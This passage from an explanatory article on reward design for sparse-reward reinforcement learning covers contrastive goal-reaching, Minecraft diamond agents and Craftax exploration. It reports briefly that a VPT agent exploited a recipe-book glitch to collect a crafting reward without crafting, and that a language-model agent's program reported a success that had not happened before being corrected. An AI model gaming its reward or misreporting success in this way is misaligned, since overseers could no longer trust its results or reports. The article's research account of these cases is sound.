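If the true state scores 2 and three others score 0, the fraction is 7.39/10.39, or 0.71. After training, the score approximates log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g), where Q measures how likely the agent is to reach g after taking action a in state s, and ρ measures how common g is in the data. Since ρ(g) does not depend on the action, the action with the highest score is also the most likely to lead to the goal.

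The tests included three tasks with a simulated arm (putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg) and a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Luck is a poor explanation for the agent's successes, because a random policy that succeeded on average once in 200,000 episodes would have had a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 600,000.

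Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up. It did much better than the same algorithm with a human-chosen mixture of easy and hard goals. It also beat soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards the policy for staying random, even when SAC had a dense reward. The SAC agent earned more of that reward as it trained but rarely reached the goal, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues had found with distance rewards.

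Liu and colleagues had expected the method to fail, because the agent's value estimates for a goal it has never reached should be meaningless. They had no theory to explain its success, but their experiments narrowed the possible explanations. Replacing φ and ψ with one network that took state, action and goal together made exploration ineffective. Training the policy only on the final goal also hurt performance, even though the agent pursued only that goal when collecting data. The method does not guarantee broad exploration. In a maze with an impossible goal, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left many places unexplored.

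In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that network size can also limit what a contrastive agent learns. They kept the learning method the same and increased the depth from the usual 4 layers to 64, and in some tests to 1,024. The agents had no demonstrations or dense reward. The time they spent near the goal, which was the measure of performance, rose two- to fivefold on arm tasks and more than 50-fold on some tasks with a simulated humanoid.

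Performance often jumped as networks got deeper. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards its target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a U-shaped maze, a 64-layer agent collapsed at the dividing wall, while a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it. Deep contrastive agents beat all the other methods on eight of ten tasks. The exceptions were the humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster at first but the contrastive agents eventually caught up. The shallow and deep agents had the same goals and the same lack of reward, so sparse feedback alone cannot explain the shallow agents' failures.

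### When a binary reward is hard

Some binary rewards need no special method. In Reacher, a simulated arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. Nishimori and Parmas (2026), in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced the task's usual distance reward with a reward of 1 for each step the fingertip was within 0.01 of the target and 0 otherwise. A random policy averaged 0.15 out of a possible 50. Ordinary SAC averaged 29.24, and their method, which is meant to encourage exploration, scored between 27.93 and 32.44 depending on its settings. They concluded that the task was not hard enough to require deep exploration.

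The random policy's score explains why. No episode can earn more than 50, so an average of 0.15 means that at least one episode in 333 reached the target. Over the 60,000 episodes of training, even a policy that learned nothing would be expected to succeed at least 180 times. The table compares this with the other tasks:

| Task | Success rate of a random policy | Result with a binary reward |
|---|---|---|
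| Reacher | At least 1 in 333 | SAC learns it |
| 13 bits | At most 1 in 630 | DQN learns it |
| 40 bits | At most 1 in 27 billion | DQN needs HER |
| Lid, block and peg | None in 600,000 | SAC rarely reaches the goal |

In Vastola and Rajan's model, a small, distant target slows learning far more than a delayed reward does. A curriculum can reduce this slowdown by adjusting the agent's random variation to match its current distance from the target, so that the agent keeps hitting the target often enough to learn. If the variation is small and isn't adjusted, doubling the initial distance from three to six times the target's size makes learning more than 100,000 times slower. With the curriculum, learning time grows roughly with the cube of the distance, so the same doubling makes learning less than ten times slower. Learning time still grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions.

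A similar effect can arise without a designed curriculum. When the target's position varies widely between episodes and the agent can observe what determines it, early learning makes the agent's endpoints more varied. The agent then hits the target more often, and the slowdown again becomes polynomial. This may be related to the faster learning Andrychowicz and colleagues saw with varied targets, although their agent also learned from substitute goals.

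The model's agent commits to all its movements at the start, and no movement changes what a later one can do. This leaves out a difficulty of handling objects, because a real or simulated arm has to grip a peg before it can lift it, and lift it before it can insert it. A random policy seldom completes the first step, so it can fail even when the hole is large and close by.

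## Minecraft and one payment per new item

A Minecraft player faces a much longer chain of prerequisites than a robot arm inserting a peg. Every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world of one-metre blocks. The player breaks blocks, collects the material and crafts it into tools that can break harder blocks.

Much of the research on the game concerns one task, which is to obtain a diamond, a rare item found deep underground. MineRL, a research platform built on Minecraft, held competitions on this task and rewarded agents for 12 items:

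| Item | How the player gets it |
|---|---|
| Log | Chop a tree |
| Plank | Craft from a log |
| Stick | Craft from planks |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at the table |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with the wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from cobblestone and sticks at the table |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe |
| Furnace | Craft from cobblestone at the table |
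| Iron ingot | Smelt iron ore in the furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft from ingots and sticks at the table |
| Diamond | Mine with the iron pickaxe |

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used this list and gave the agent a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode. The agent also lost 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each heart it recovered. Since the agent starts with full health, getting hurt and healing again never produces a net gain in reward. An episode ended when the agent died or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes of play). Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

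### Eleven rewards before the diamond

If only the diamond gave a reward, an untrained agent would have to get through all 12 stages by luck in a single episode. With a one in ten chance at each stage, it would find a diamond once in 10¹² episodes. Rewarding every stage shortens the wait as it did on the stepping stones, to 120 episodes if the agent masters each stage immediately. (The one in ten is an illustration, but in the simpler game Craftax researchers can measure how often an untrained agent reaches each achievement.)

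Each item also makes the next one easier to find. Hafner and colleagues gave their agent 25 actions, including moving, turning the camera, attacking and crafting particular items. An agent that has a log and picks among these actions at random will try to craft planks after 25 steps on average. Once it has learned to fetch logs, it reaches this point in almost every episode.

Discounting is a second reason for intermediate rewards. The agent used a discount factor of 0.997, so a diamond 24,000 steps away (about 20 minutes of play) adds only 5 × 10⁻³² to the return. An item 300 steps away adds 0.41, which is large enough to learn from.

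Unless the agent finds a tool in a treasure chest, it must collect the other 11 items to reach the diamond, so every successful episode earns the same 12 rewards before discounting. The intermediate rewards still change the task, because they can favour caution. Suppose one policy gets a diamond in 10 percent of episodes and dies with five items in the rest, while another always gets the first 11 items but never the diamond. The first averages 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.7 and the second averages 11. If only the diamond were rewarded, the first policy would score higher.

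### Why each item pays only once

If every log gave a reward of 1, an agent that chopped one every 100 steps would earn 360 in a full episode. That is 30 times what it could earn by going all the way to the diamond, so it would have the same incentive to stay among the trees as the first bicycle agent had to ride in circles. A milestone reward removes this incentive because only the first log earns a reward.

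The rewards have to reset each episode. If the first log earned a reward only once in all of training, the agent would have little reason to collect another in the next episode until it had learned to make something from logs.

Rewarding each item only once also makes the reward depend on the past. The first log gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, even if the screen looks the same both times. Hafner and colleagues therefore gave the agent the image, its current inventory, and the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode. The agent can use these maximums to work out which rewards are still available.

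The agent still needs more than one of some items. The table and the three pickaxes take 11 planks in total, and a log makes four planks, so the agent needs at least three logs. It also needs 11 pieces of cobblestone and three iron ingots. Under a strict milestone reward, the agent receives nothing for the extra pieces and has to learn their value from the items they help it obtain.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a variant that also rewards some extra pieces of the same item. The task is to make an iron pickaxe, and the reward covers 12 kinds of event, each up to a fixed number of times per episode. The first four logs earn 1 each, the first three pieces of iron ore 4 each, the first three ingots 10 each and the pickaxe 30. An episode can earn at most 140, so farming is still impossible. Setting such limits requires detailed knowledge of the game.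 For example, the limit of three ingots matches the recipe for the pickaxe.

### The first block and the last

Even with a reward for the first log, an untrained agent has almost no chance of getting one in the ordinary game. To break a block, the player has to hold down the mouse button without interruption. Hafner and colleagues calculated that an agent choosing uniformly among 25 actions would break a wood block directly in front of it with probability

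(1/25)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁶⁰

The calculation assumes 400 steps, or 20 seconds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) estimate that collecting a log takes 60 steps, or three seconds. With 25 actions to choose from at each step, that gives a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁴, which is still negligible. Baker and colleagues calculate a random policy's chance as (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸, because they assume that it attacks on half of all steps.

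Hafner and colleagues made blocks break within a few steps, depending on the material. They argued that holding a button down for hundreds of steps is not what makes Minecraft an interesting problem. If a block takes three steps to break, random actions succeed once in 15,625 tries, and a full episode has 36,000 steps.

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) had approached the same difficulty by adding an action that repeats the attack for a fixed number of steps, fewer for better tools. This resembles the repeated random actions that Dabney and colleagues used in Atari games, except that here the designer chooses when repetition is useful.

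Another fault in the original MineRL environment was that it ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore. Sometimes the diamond goes straight into the player's inventory, but sometimes it drops to the ground and the player has to pick it up. In the second case, the episode ended before the agent could collect the diamond and its reward, so the agent earned no more than one that had stopped at the iron pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues found this and other faults by having people play the game. They removed the rule, so only death or the time limit ended an episode.

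### Learning 107 items on request

Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained a goal-conditioned policy to fetch whichever of 107 items the program requested. The agent had five minutes per request and earned a reward of 1 for success. It then received a new request in the same world. The target list also contained six items that later turned out to be impossible to obtain.

The agents learned with PPO from random parameters. Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it on at least 5 percent of requests:

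| Training method | Items learned |
|---|---|
| Requests drawn uniformly | 17 |
| Uniform requests and a fixed bonus | 43 |
| Uniform requests and a bonus for unmastered items | About 70 |
| Learning-progress curriculum and a bonus for unmastered items | 82 |

When the program drew requests uniformly and gave no bonus, the agent learned to get only items available on the surface, such as dirt, saplings and some wooden tools. Collecting iron ore earned a reward only if the program had asked for it, which it did in under 1% of requests. Most requests were also for items far beyond the agent's current abilities, so it learned nothing from them.

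The fixed bonus rewarded items regardless of the request. The Nth piece of an item in an episode earned 0.05 × 0.5ᴺ. To stop the agent from dropping an item and picking it up again for another reward, the program gave the bonus only when the agent had more of the item than at any earlier point in the episode.

This bonus helped the agent discover new items but could also distract it. The series 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … adds up to at most 1, so the agent could earn almost 0.05 per episode from one item. Collecting twenty easy items could earn it nearly as much as fulfilling a request. An agent asked for something difficult might earn more reward by ignoring the request and collecting items it already knew how to get.

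The third method therefore dropped an item from the bonus once the agent obtained it on more than 10 percent of requests, and restored it if the success rate fell below that level. With the easy items excluded, Kanitscheider and colleagues could raise the bonus coefficient to 0.5. The bonus now encouraged the agent to discover new items, while the ordinary reward for requests encouraged it to practice items it had already learned to obtain. The agent still had a reason to fetch logs, because it needed them for items that earned a bonus.

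The curriculum changed which items the program requested. It favoured items whose success rate had recently changed, on the grounds that the agent was probably learning something about them. For each item it kept two running averages of the success rate, p_fast and a smoother, slower one, p_slow. Its measure of learning progress was

LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|

where

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

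The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.19, while a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as only 0.02. About 90 percent of the program's requests were then for the roughly 20 percent of items with the most progress.

A simpler curriculum that requests items with a middling success rate can keep requesting an item after the agent has nothing left to learn about it. If the agent starts in a jungle in 20 percent of episodes, for example, it can obtain jungle planks at most 20 percent of the time, however skilled it becomes. A curriculum based on learning progress drops the planks once the agent stops improving at obtaining them. Schmidhuber's remedy for the noisy-television problem also relies on learning progress.

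The measure also counts falling success rates, which helps prevent forgetting. In a version that counted only improvements, a small gain on saplings could lead to more requests for saplings. These requests kept the agent on the surface, where it improved at other surface items but forgot how to get things underground. The agent learned 79 items at its best in this version, but it repeatedly forgot and relearned many of them. With the two-way measure, a drop in performance on underground items led to more requests for them.

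Kanitscheider and colleagues plotted only one run per method, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics cards. They report that results varied little between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 17 and 82 items, but it could easily explain the difference between 79 and 82.

The bonus also accounts for more of the gain than the curriculum. The agent gained about 53 of the 65 additional items before the curriculum was added. The experiment did not test the curriculum without a bonus, so it does not show what the curriculum would have achieved alone.

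### How Dreamer learns between rewards

Hafner and colleagues dispensed with the curriculum. Their agent, Dreamer, is the third version of a general learning method and also appears in the Montezuma's Revenge comparison as DreamerV3. It trains three networks together:

- The world model turns each observation into a compact code and predicts how the code will change after each action, what reward will follow and whether the episode will continue.
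- The critic estimates the return from each state.
- The actor chooses actions.

The actor and critic learn from imagined sequences of about 15 steps. Each sequence starts from a moment in the agent's memory, and the world model generates the rest. The critic estimates any rewards beyond the end of the sequence.

The world model is useful when rewards are sparse because it gets a training signal at every step. It learns to reconstruct the image and the inventory even when the agent receives no reward, so the agent can learn what trees look like and what happens when it attacks one before it gets its first reward. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters on 14 varied tasks by blocking different training signals from influencing the world model. Performance depended more on reconstruction than on predicting rewards and values.

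Dreamer also trains repeatedly on rare successes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the memory holds 5 million steps and that in Minecraft the agent trained on 32 remembered steps for every new one. The original DQN replayed each step about eight times. Unlike DQN, which can only replay what happened, Dreamer can also practise different continuations from a remembered moment.

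Return normalisation addresses the problem of how random the agent should be. Dreamer's actor receives an entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient of 0.0003. Without normalisation, the same coefficient would be too small in a game with large rewards and too large in a game with small ones. Dreamer measures the range S between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smooths it over time, and trains the actor on

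(return − critic's estimate) / max(1, S)

Dreamer divides returns by their range only when that range exceeds 1, so a range of 5 shrinks to about 1 and a smaller range than 1 stays unchanged. This matters before the agent collects its first log. Suppose returns at that stage differ only by errors of about 0.001. With 25 actions, the entropy bonus is at most 0.0003 × ln 25, or about 0.001, which is large enough to keep the policy random. Many methods would divide the errors by their own standard deviation, enlarging them to about 1, and the agent would then learn to favor some actions because of those errors alone.

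With random initial parameters, the reward predictor and the critic can predict large rewards that do not exist, which delays learning. Hafner and colleagues therefore set the output weights of both to zero at the start, so that the agent predicts no reward until it has received some.

### Diamonds in every run

Hafner and colleagues trained ten Dreamer agents for 100 million steps each, with the same settings that they used for more than 150 other tasks. That is about 58 days of play, or 2,800 full-length episodes. For comparison, they trained PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA, a policy-gradient method designed to learn from many copies of a game at once. The average returns come from the earlier version of the paper:

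| Method | Average return after 100 million steps | Agents that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 5.1 | None |

Each item earns a reward of 1, so Dreamer's return of 9.1 means that it obtained about nine of the 12 items in an average episode. Some of the other methods got as far as the iron pickaxe but no further.

Dreamer found diamonds but did not learn to obtain them reliably. At the end of training, it obtained a diamond in 0.4 percent of episodes. Its success rates were still rising, so this figure partly reflects when training stopped.

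The comparison gives each method equal experience but not equal computation. Hafner and colleagues note that PPO runs about ten times faster than Dreamer at this setting, unless the game is the bottleneck. With equal computing time, PPO might have played several times as many episodes. However, Hafner and colleagues tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft and did not change Dreamer's settings.

### How far "from scratch" holds

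Dreamer fits the definition of an agent trained from scratch, but its designers contributed their knowledge of Minecraft through the task.

The milestones were probably the most important contribution. Someone who knew the game had listed the items that lead to a diamond, and the agent earned a reward for each. It still had to find out how to obtain them, but it never had to find out that a furnace was worth making. (Language models can also generate intermediate rewards for a diamond task, so the list need not come from a person.)

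Dreamer also didn't have to search for the mouse movements that craft an item, because it could craft with a single action if it had the materials. In the ordinary game, a player opens a menu and drags materials into place with the mouse. Baker and colleagues found that skilled players need about 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions, to gather wood and make a crafting table this way. Faster block breaking made it possible for Dreamer to collect its first log.

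These aids made the task possible, but it was still hard. PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA had the same milestones, actions and fast-breaking blocks, and none of them found a diamond. The results are therefore good evidence for Dreamer's learning method, but little evidence of whether an agent could learn Minecraft through a keyboard and mouse with a reward only at the end.

Hafner and colleagues describe Dreamer as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum. Starting from random parameters, Kanitscheider and colleagues' best agent had already learned to obtain a few diamond items, but it used a curriculum and much more experience than Dreamer. That agent had made about 860 million decisions by the end of training, equivalent to roughly five years of play.

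### Starting from human play

Baker and colleagues kept the ordinary keyboard and mouse controls and normal block-breaking speed. They considered most simple tasks nearly impossible to learn from scratch under these conditions, so they first trained a policy to imitate people.

Many Minecraft videos are online, but few come with a record of which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while a program recorded their actions. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers the player's action from the frames before and after it. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled actions. They called the method Video PreTraining, or VPT.

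The resulting policy could chop trees and occasionally make a crafting table, averaging 0.19 tables per hour compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Reinforcement learning then improved it enough to craft diamond tools, which takes skilled people at least 20 minutes. The agent had already learned to collect logs through imitation, so it could start earning rewards almost immediately.

Human habits also helped where the rewards were misleading. A placed crafting table is useful again later, but an agent that has already been rewarded for one gets nothing for picking it up. People usually take their tools with them, and the policy had learned to do the same.

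However, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, describes how the agent found a loophole in this reward. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player cannot use it, and the game does not record a crafting event. But the reward function checked the inventory, so it counted the item as obtained.

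The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table in this way without using any wood. It then had no real table and could not make a wooden pickaxe. Rewarding each item only once limited how much the agent could gain, but could not prevent it from earning that reward for the wrong behavior. The researchers suspected this was the main reason training from the general VPT policy failed to get even as far as the pickaxe.

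The problem did not occur when the researchers started from a version that had received extra training on the first few minutes of human games. They suggested that this version was already good enough at ordinary crafting to go on to the later items. An agent that cannot yet make a pickaxe loses nothing by making a false table, but one that can use a real table loses the later rewards, so the loophole stops being attractive.

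*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), an account of a 2022 competition, reports that one VPT model obtained diamonds in 20 percent of episodes, about 50 times Dreamer's rate, although the VPT model had harder controls. The competition's task was to obtain a diamond shovel, and each entry's score was its best result in 20 episodes. An agent with a 20 percent success rate has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one diamond in 20 episodes, compared with 8 percent at Dreamer's rate.

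### Learning without playing

Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds without playing the game at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of the recordings that paid players had made for VPT. The training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the video, given the players' actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining particular items.
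3. The agent improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

The players had already explored the game, so the agent never had to find its first log by chance. It earned rewards only in imagined sequences that started from recorded moments. Designers still provided the order of the items, this time as instructions. During testing, the agent followed a fixed list of prompts that specified each task on the way to the diamond.

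Dreamer 4 played 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, using a keyboard and mouse. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent. A vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes. Reinforcement learning inside the world model helped most with the items that were hardest to get.

Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent of episodes, or about seven times. That is not clearly better or worse than the original Dreamer's 0.4 percent, because Dreamer 4 had twice as much time but had to hold down the mouse button and craft through the menus.

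### Finishing the game by writing programs

In October 2026, a team of four language-model agents finished Minecraft. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave the agents only the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Each agent ran on Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon. The team had iron tools and diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

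The agents received no rewards for intermediate items, and their instructions contained no strategy for the game. They didn't need milestone rewards because they could plan the intermediate steps themselves, presumably using knowledge of Minecraft from the model's earlier training, which an agent trained from scratch would lack.

They also played through a much more convenient interface. They wrote 2,783 short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, a library that controls a Minecraft player, instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys. A program could make the player walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. The agents then read a text report of the player's position, health, inventory and any errors. A single dig command replaced the 60 consecutive button presses that had made the first log unreachable.

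The text reports also gave the agents more to learn from than a reward would have. The dragon killed the agents 69 times, and for hours its health kept returning to the maximum. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on top of nearby pillars were healing the dragon, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten crystals and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. A reward only for the dragon's death would have been zero throughout this time and contained no information about the crystals.

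The agents stored what they learned in shared notes and reusable code, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function. A piece of code that avoids the problem appears in 655 of the team's later programs.

Faldor and colleagues confirmed the victory from the game server's log, which records the achievement for defeating the dragon. The log is more reliable than an agent's own report. At one point, a program reported a success that had not happened, and the agent responsible corrected the message two minutes later.

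The result comes from one world on the Easy setting, so it does not show how often such a team would succeed. The rules were also more forgiving than in Dreamer's diamond task, where a death ends the episode. The four players died 605 times before the win, and each time they came back to life in the same world, where their teammates could sometimes recover the items they had dropped.

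## Craftax and the achievements within reach

Minecraft is slow to simulate, so researchers often study milestone rewards in simpler games. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights zombies. An agent earns a milestone reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements.

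*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter rewritten to run on a graphics card, and Craftax, a much larger game built on top of it. Craftax has 43 actions and adds eight underground floors to the surface world. Every episode takes place in a new world. An agent can train for a billion steps, equivalent to more than six years of human play, in about an hour on one card.

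The game has 67 achievements, and the harder ones earn larger milestone rewards:

| Category | Achievements | Points each | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | Collect wood, make an iron pickaxe |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | Enter the dungeon, defeat a gnome warrior |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | Learn the fireball spell, enter the troll mines |
| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | Enter the fire realm, defeat the final boss |

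The maximum is 226 points. The agent also loses 0.1 for each point of damage and gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers.

Matthews and colleagues first tried giving agents 1 point per achievement. Agents usually died soon after entering the dungeon, so they learned to stay out. Suppose an agent on the surface can expect two more basic achievements if it stays, and will probably die if it goes down. With equal rewards, going down earns 1 point and gives up 2. If entering the dungeon earns 3 points instead, going down is the better choice, and the agent gets a chance to learn how to survive there.

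### What an untrained network finds

In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) measured how many achievements an agent unlocks before training. She ran a randomly initialised network, which chooses its actions almost uniformly, for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. It unlocked 14 of the 67 achievements at least once. Waking up, placing a plant and making a wooden pickaxe were easy, but placing stone had an estimated probability of only 0.01 and entering the dungeon 0.004.

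The waiting-time formula turns these estimates into numbers of episodes:

| Achievement | Probability per episode | Average wait | Wait for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place stone | 0.01 | 100 episodes | About 300 episodes |
| Enter the dungeon | 0.004 | 250 episodes | About 750 episodes |

Even if each episode lasted 10,000 steps, an agent would need only 2.5 million steps on average to reach the dungeon. That takes less than ten seconds at about 267,000 steps per second, the top training speed Matthews and colleagues measured.

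The dungeon estimate rests on only four episodes, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.01. The zeros are also inconclusive, because an achievement with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 episodes. Cornelisse infers that the 53 missing achievements require learning, which must be true of defeating the final boss eight floors down. But a billion steps of random play would contain at least 100,000 episodes, enough to find an achievement with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about ten times. Random play may therefore reach some of the 53 in a longer run.

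### How each achievement changes what comes next

These probabilities apply only to the untrained network. Cornelisse uses the term reachability for how likely the policy is to stumble on new achievements after an update. Each update changes the probability of unlocking an achievement, so the average wait for it changes too. (Researchers also use reachability to study generalisation to new levels.)

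The main achievements form two chains:

- **Tools:** wood → crafting table → wooden pickaxe → stone → stone pickaxe → iron → iron pickaxe → diamond
- **Floors:** surface → dungeon → Gnomish Mines → sewers → vault → troll mines → fire realm → ice realm → graveyard

Suppose an untrained agent makes a wooden pickaxe in 10 percent of episodes and places stone, which requires the pickaxe, in 1 percent. It therefore places stone in one out of ten episodes in which it has the pickaxe. Once it has learned to make the pickaxe every time, it will place stone about once every 10 episodes instead of once every 100, even though it has learned nothing about stone.

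The two chains meet in the dungeon. An agent can find the ladder down without tools, which is why an untrained network sometimes enters. Once there, the agent must fight, because according to *SCALAR* (2026), the way to the Gnomish Mines opens only after the player kills eight orcs. Better tools and armour help the agent survive long enough to kill them.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, recorded how often trained agents got further. They trained three PPO agents with a transformer network for memory. The table combines their figures with those from Cornelisse and *SCALAR*, so the rows come from different agents:

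| Agent | Achievement | Episodes that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Enter the dungeon | 0.4% |
| Most trained agents in *SCALAR* | Enter the dungeon | 80–95% |
| PPO after 1 billion steps | Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0.5% |
| PPO after 2 billion steps | Enter the Gnomish Mines | 5.4% |
| PPO after 2 billion steps | Defeat a gnome warrior | None of 30,720 |

An agent trained for 1 billion steps reached the mines about as rarely as an untrained agent reached the dungeon. Gnome warriors live only in the mines, so the agent could not start learning to fight them until it was good at killing orcs.

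Chance has a large effect on when an agent reaches the next achievement. Zhu and colleagues also trained three agents on a hand-written curriculum with the same settings. After 1 billion steps, one agent defeated a warrior in 68.5 percent of the episodes in which it entered the mines, while the other two did so in about 1 percent. After 2 billion steps, the rates for all three were between 74 and 79 percent, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the results at 1 billion steps that two of the agents were unable to learn this.

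Learning can also make an achievement less likely. Matthews and colleagues found that their strongest agents defeated fewer zombies as training went on, because zombies live only on the surface and the agents were spending more time underground.

### Exploration bonuses when rewards are frequent

Matthews and colleagues tested whether exploration bonuses would help PPO in Craftax. They tried three:

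- RND, the bonus from the Montezuma's Revenge experiments;
- ICM, which rewards errors in predicting the next state, using features meant to leave out random noise;
- E3B, which rewards states that differ from those earlier in the same episode.

Each method had ten runs of a billion steps. None of the bonuses improved the return, and E3B reduced it significantly. Giving PPO a memory helped, mainly because that agent entered the dungeon much more often. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the game's rewards were already frequent enough to learn from, so the bonuses may only have distracted the agent.

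The comparison is somewhat biased towards plain PPO, because Matthews and colleagues tuned its settings first, with one run per setting, and kept those settings when they added the bonuses. They did tune the size of each bonus, though. Later work also supports their conclusion. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports that a modified PPO with neither a novelty bonus nor an entropy bonus was competitive with versions that had them.

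The bonuses did change what agents tried. Agents trained with E3B were the best at eating a plant, which the PPO agent with memory ignored. Eating one requires planting a sapling and waiting for it to ripen. Matthews and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so if ripening takes 500 steps, the 1-point reward adds less than 0.007 to the return at the moment of planting.

When the agent receives no task reward, the choice of bonus matters much more. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) trained PPO on Craftax-Classic using only exploration bonuses. Agents trained with the paper's own bonus, C-TeC, unlocked more achievements than agents trained with RND, ICM or E3B, and more than random play.

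### How people explore Crafter

People explore new games without any programmed reward. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) compared human players with agents in Crafter. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who played for up to 20 minutes. The researchers did not tell them what to aim for, and the game showed no score.

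The agents trained for a million steps each, with 13 agents per type of reward. One type received a bonus based on entropy, another a bonus based on information gain, and a third a reward for achievements. The researchers then calculated three measures from what each person or agent had done:

- **Entropy** measures how varied the visited states are. It is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Dividing time equally among four states gives 1.39. Spending 97 percent of it in one state and 1 percent in each of the others gives 0.17.
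- **Information gain** measures how new the player's experiences are. Trying an action N times in a state counts as log(1 + N) in total, so the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds about 0.10. The measure averages these gains over all the steps in an episode.
- **Empowerment** measures how much the player's actions affect what happens next. In each state, it is the greatest possible mutual information between the action and the next state, and the measure adds this up over all states. If no action has any effect on a rock, facing it contributes 0. If the player gets a pickaxe and one action now yields stone, there are two possible outcomes and the contribution is log 2, or 0.69.

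All three measures were associated with progress in both adults and children, but in children the association was weaker for information gain. The preprint *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) had found consistent associations only for entropy and empowerment. It suggests that information gain might be a poor guide because a player can score highly on it by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing.

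Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off in both people and agents, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty guides exploration better early on, and control guides it better later. This would fit Crafter, where a player soon runs out of new scenery but each tool in the chain makes new actions possible.

The study cannot show that either measure causes progress. Making a pickaxe increases a player's empowerment, whatever the player's reason for making it. The results also depend on which details of the game count as part of a state, and the sample was small.

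The agents' results are more direct evidence about reward design, because the researchers chose their rewards. Agents rewarded for achievements did better on most measures of exploration than agents given a bonus, and completed about as many achievements per episode as adults. But the agents had far more practice. At five steps per second, roughly the pace at which Matthews and colleagues played Craftax, 20 minutes of play is 6,000 steps. The adults, for their part, already had knowledge from outside the game, such as what a pickaxe is for.

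### Twenty billion steps with PPO

In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* described the first four levels of Craftax as the only ones any trained algorithm had reached. By September, Cornelisse had trained an agent that reached level 6, the fire realm. The agent has 14 million parameters and learned from scratch over 20 billion steps, using PPO and a form of memory called an LSTM. It makes armour, casts fireballs and earns a return of 162, or 71 percent of the maximum.

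All the achievements worth 1, 3 or 5 points add up to 154, so this agent must also have earned at least one of the 8-point rewards. In the October experiments by Zhu and colleagues, no agent earned any. The table compares their average returns with Cornelisse's:

| Agent | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
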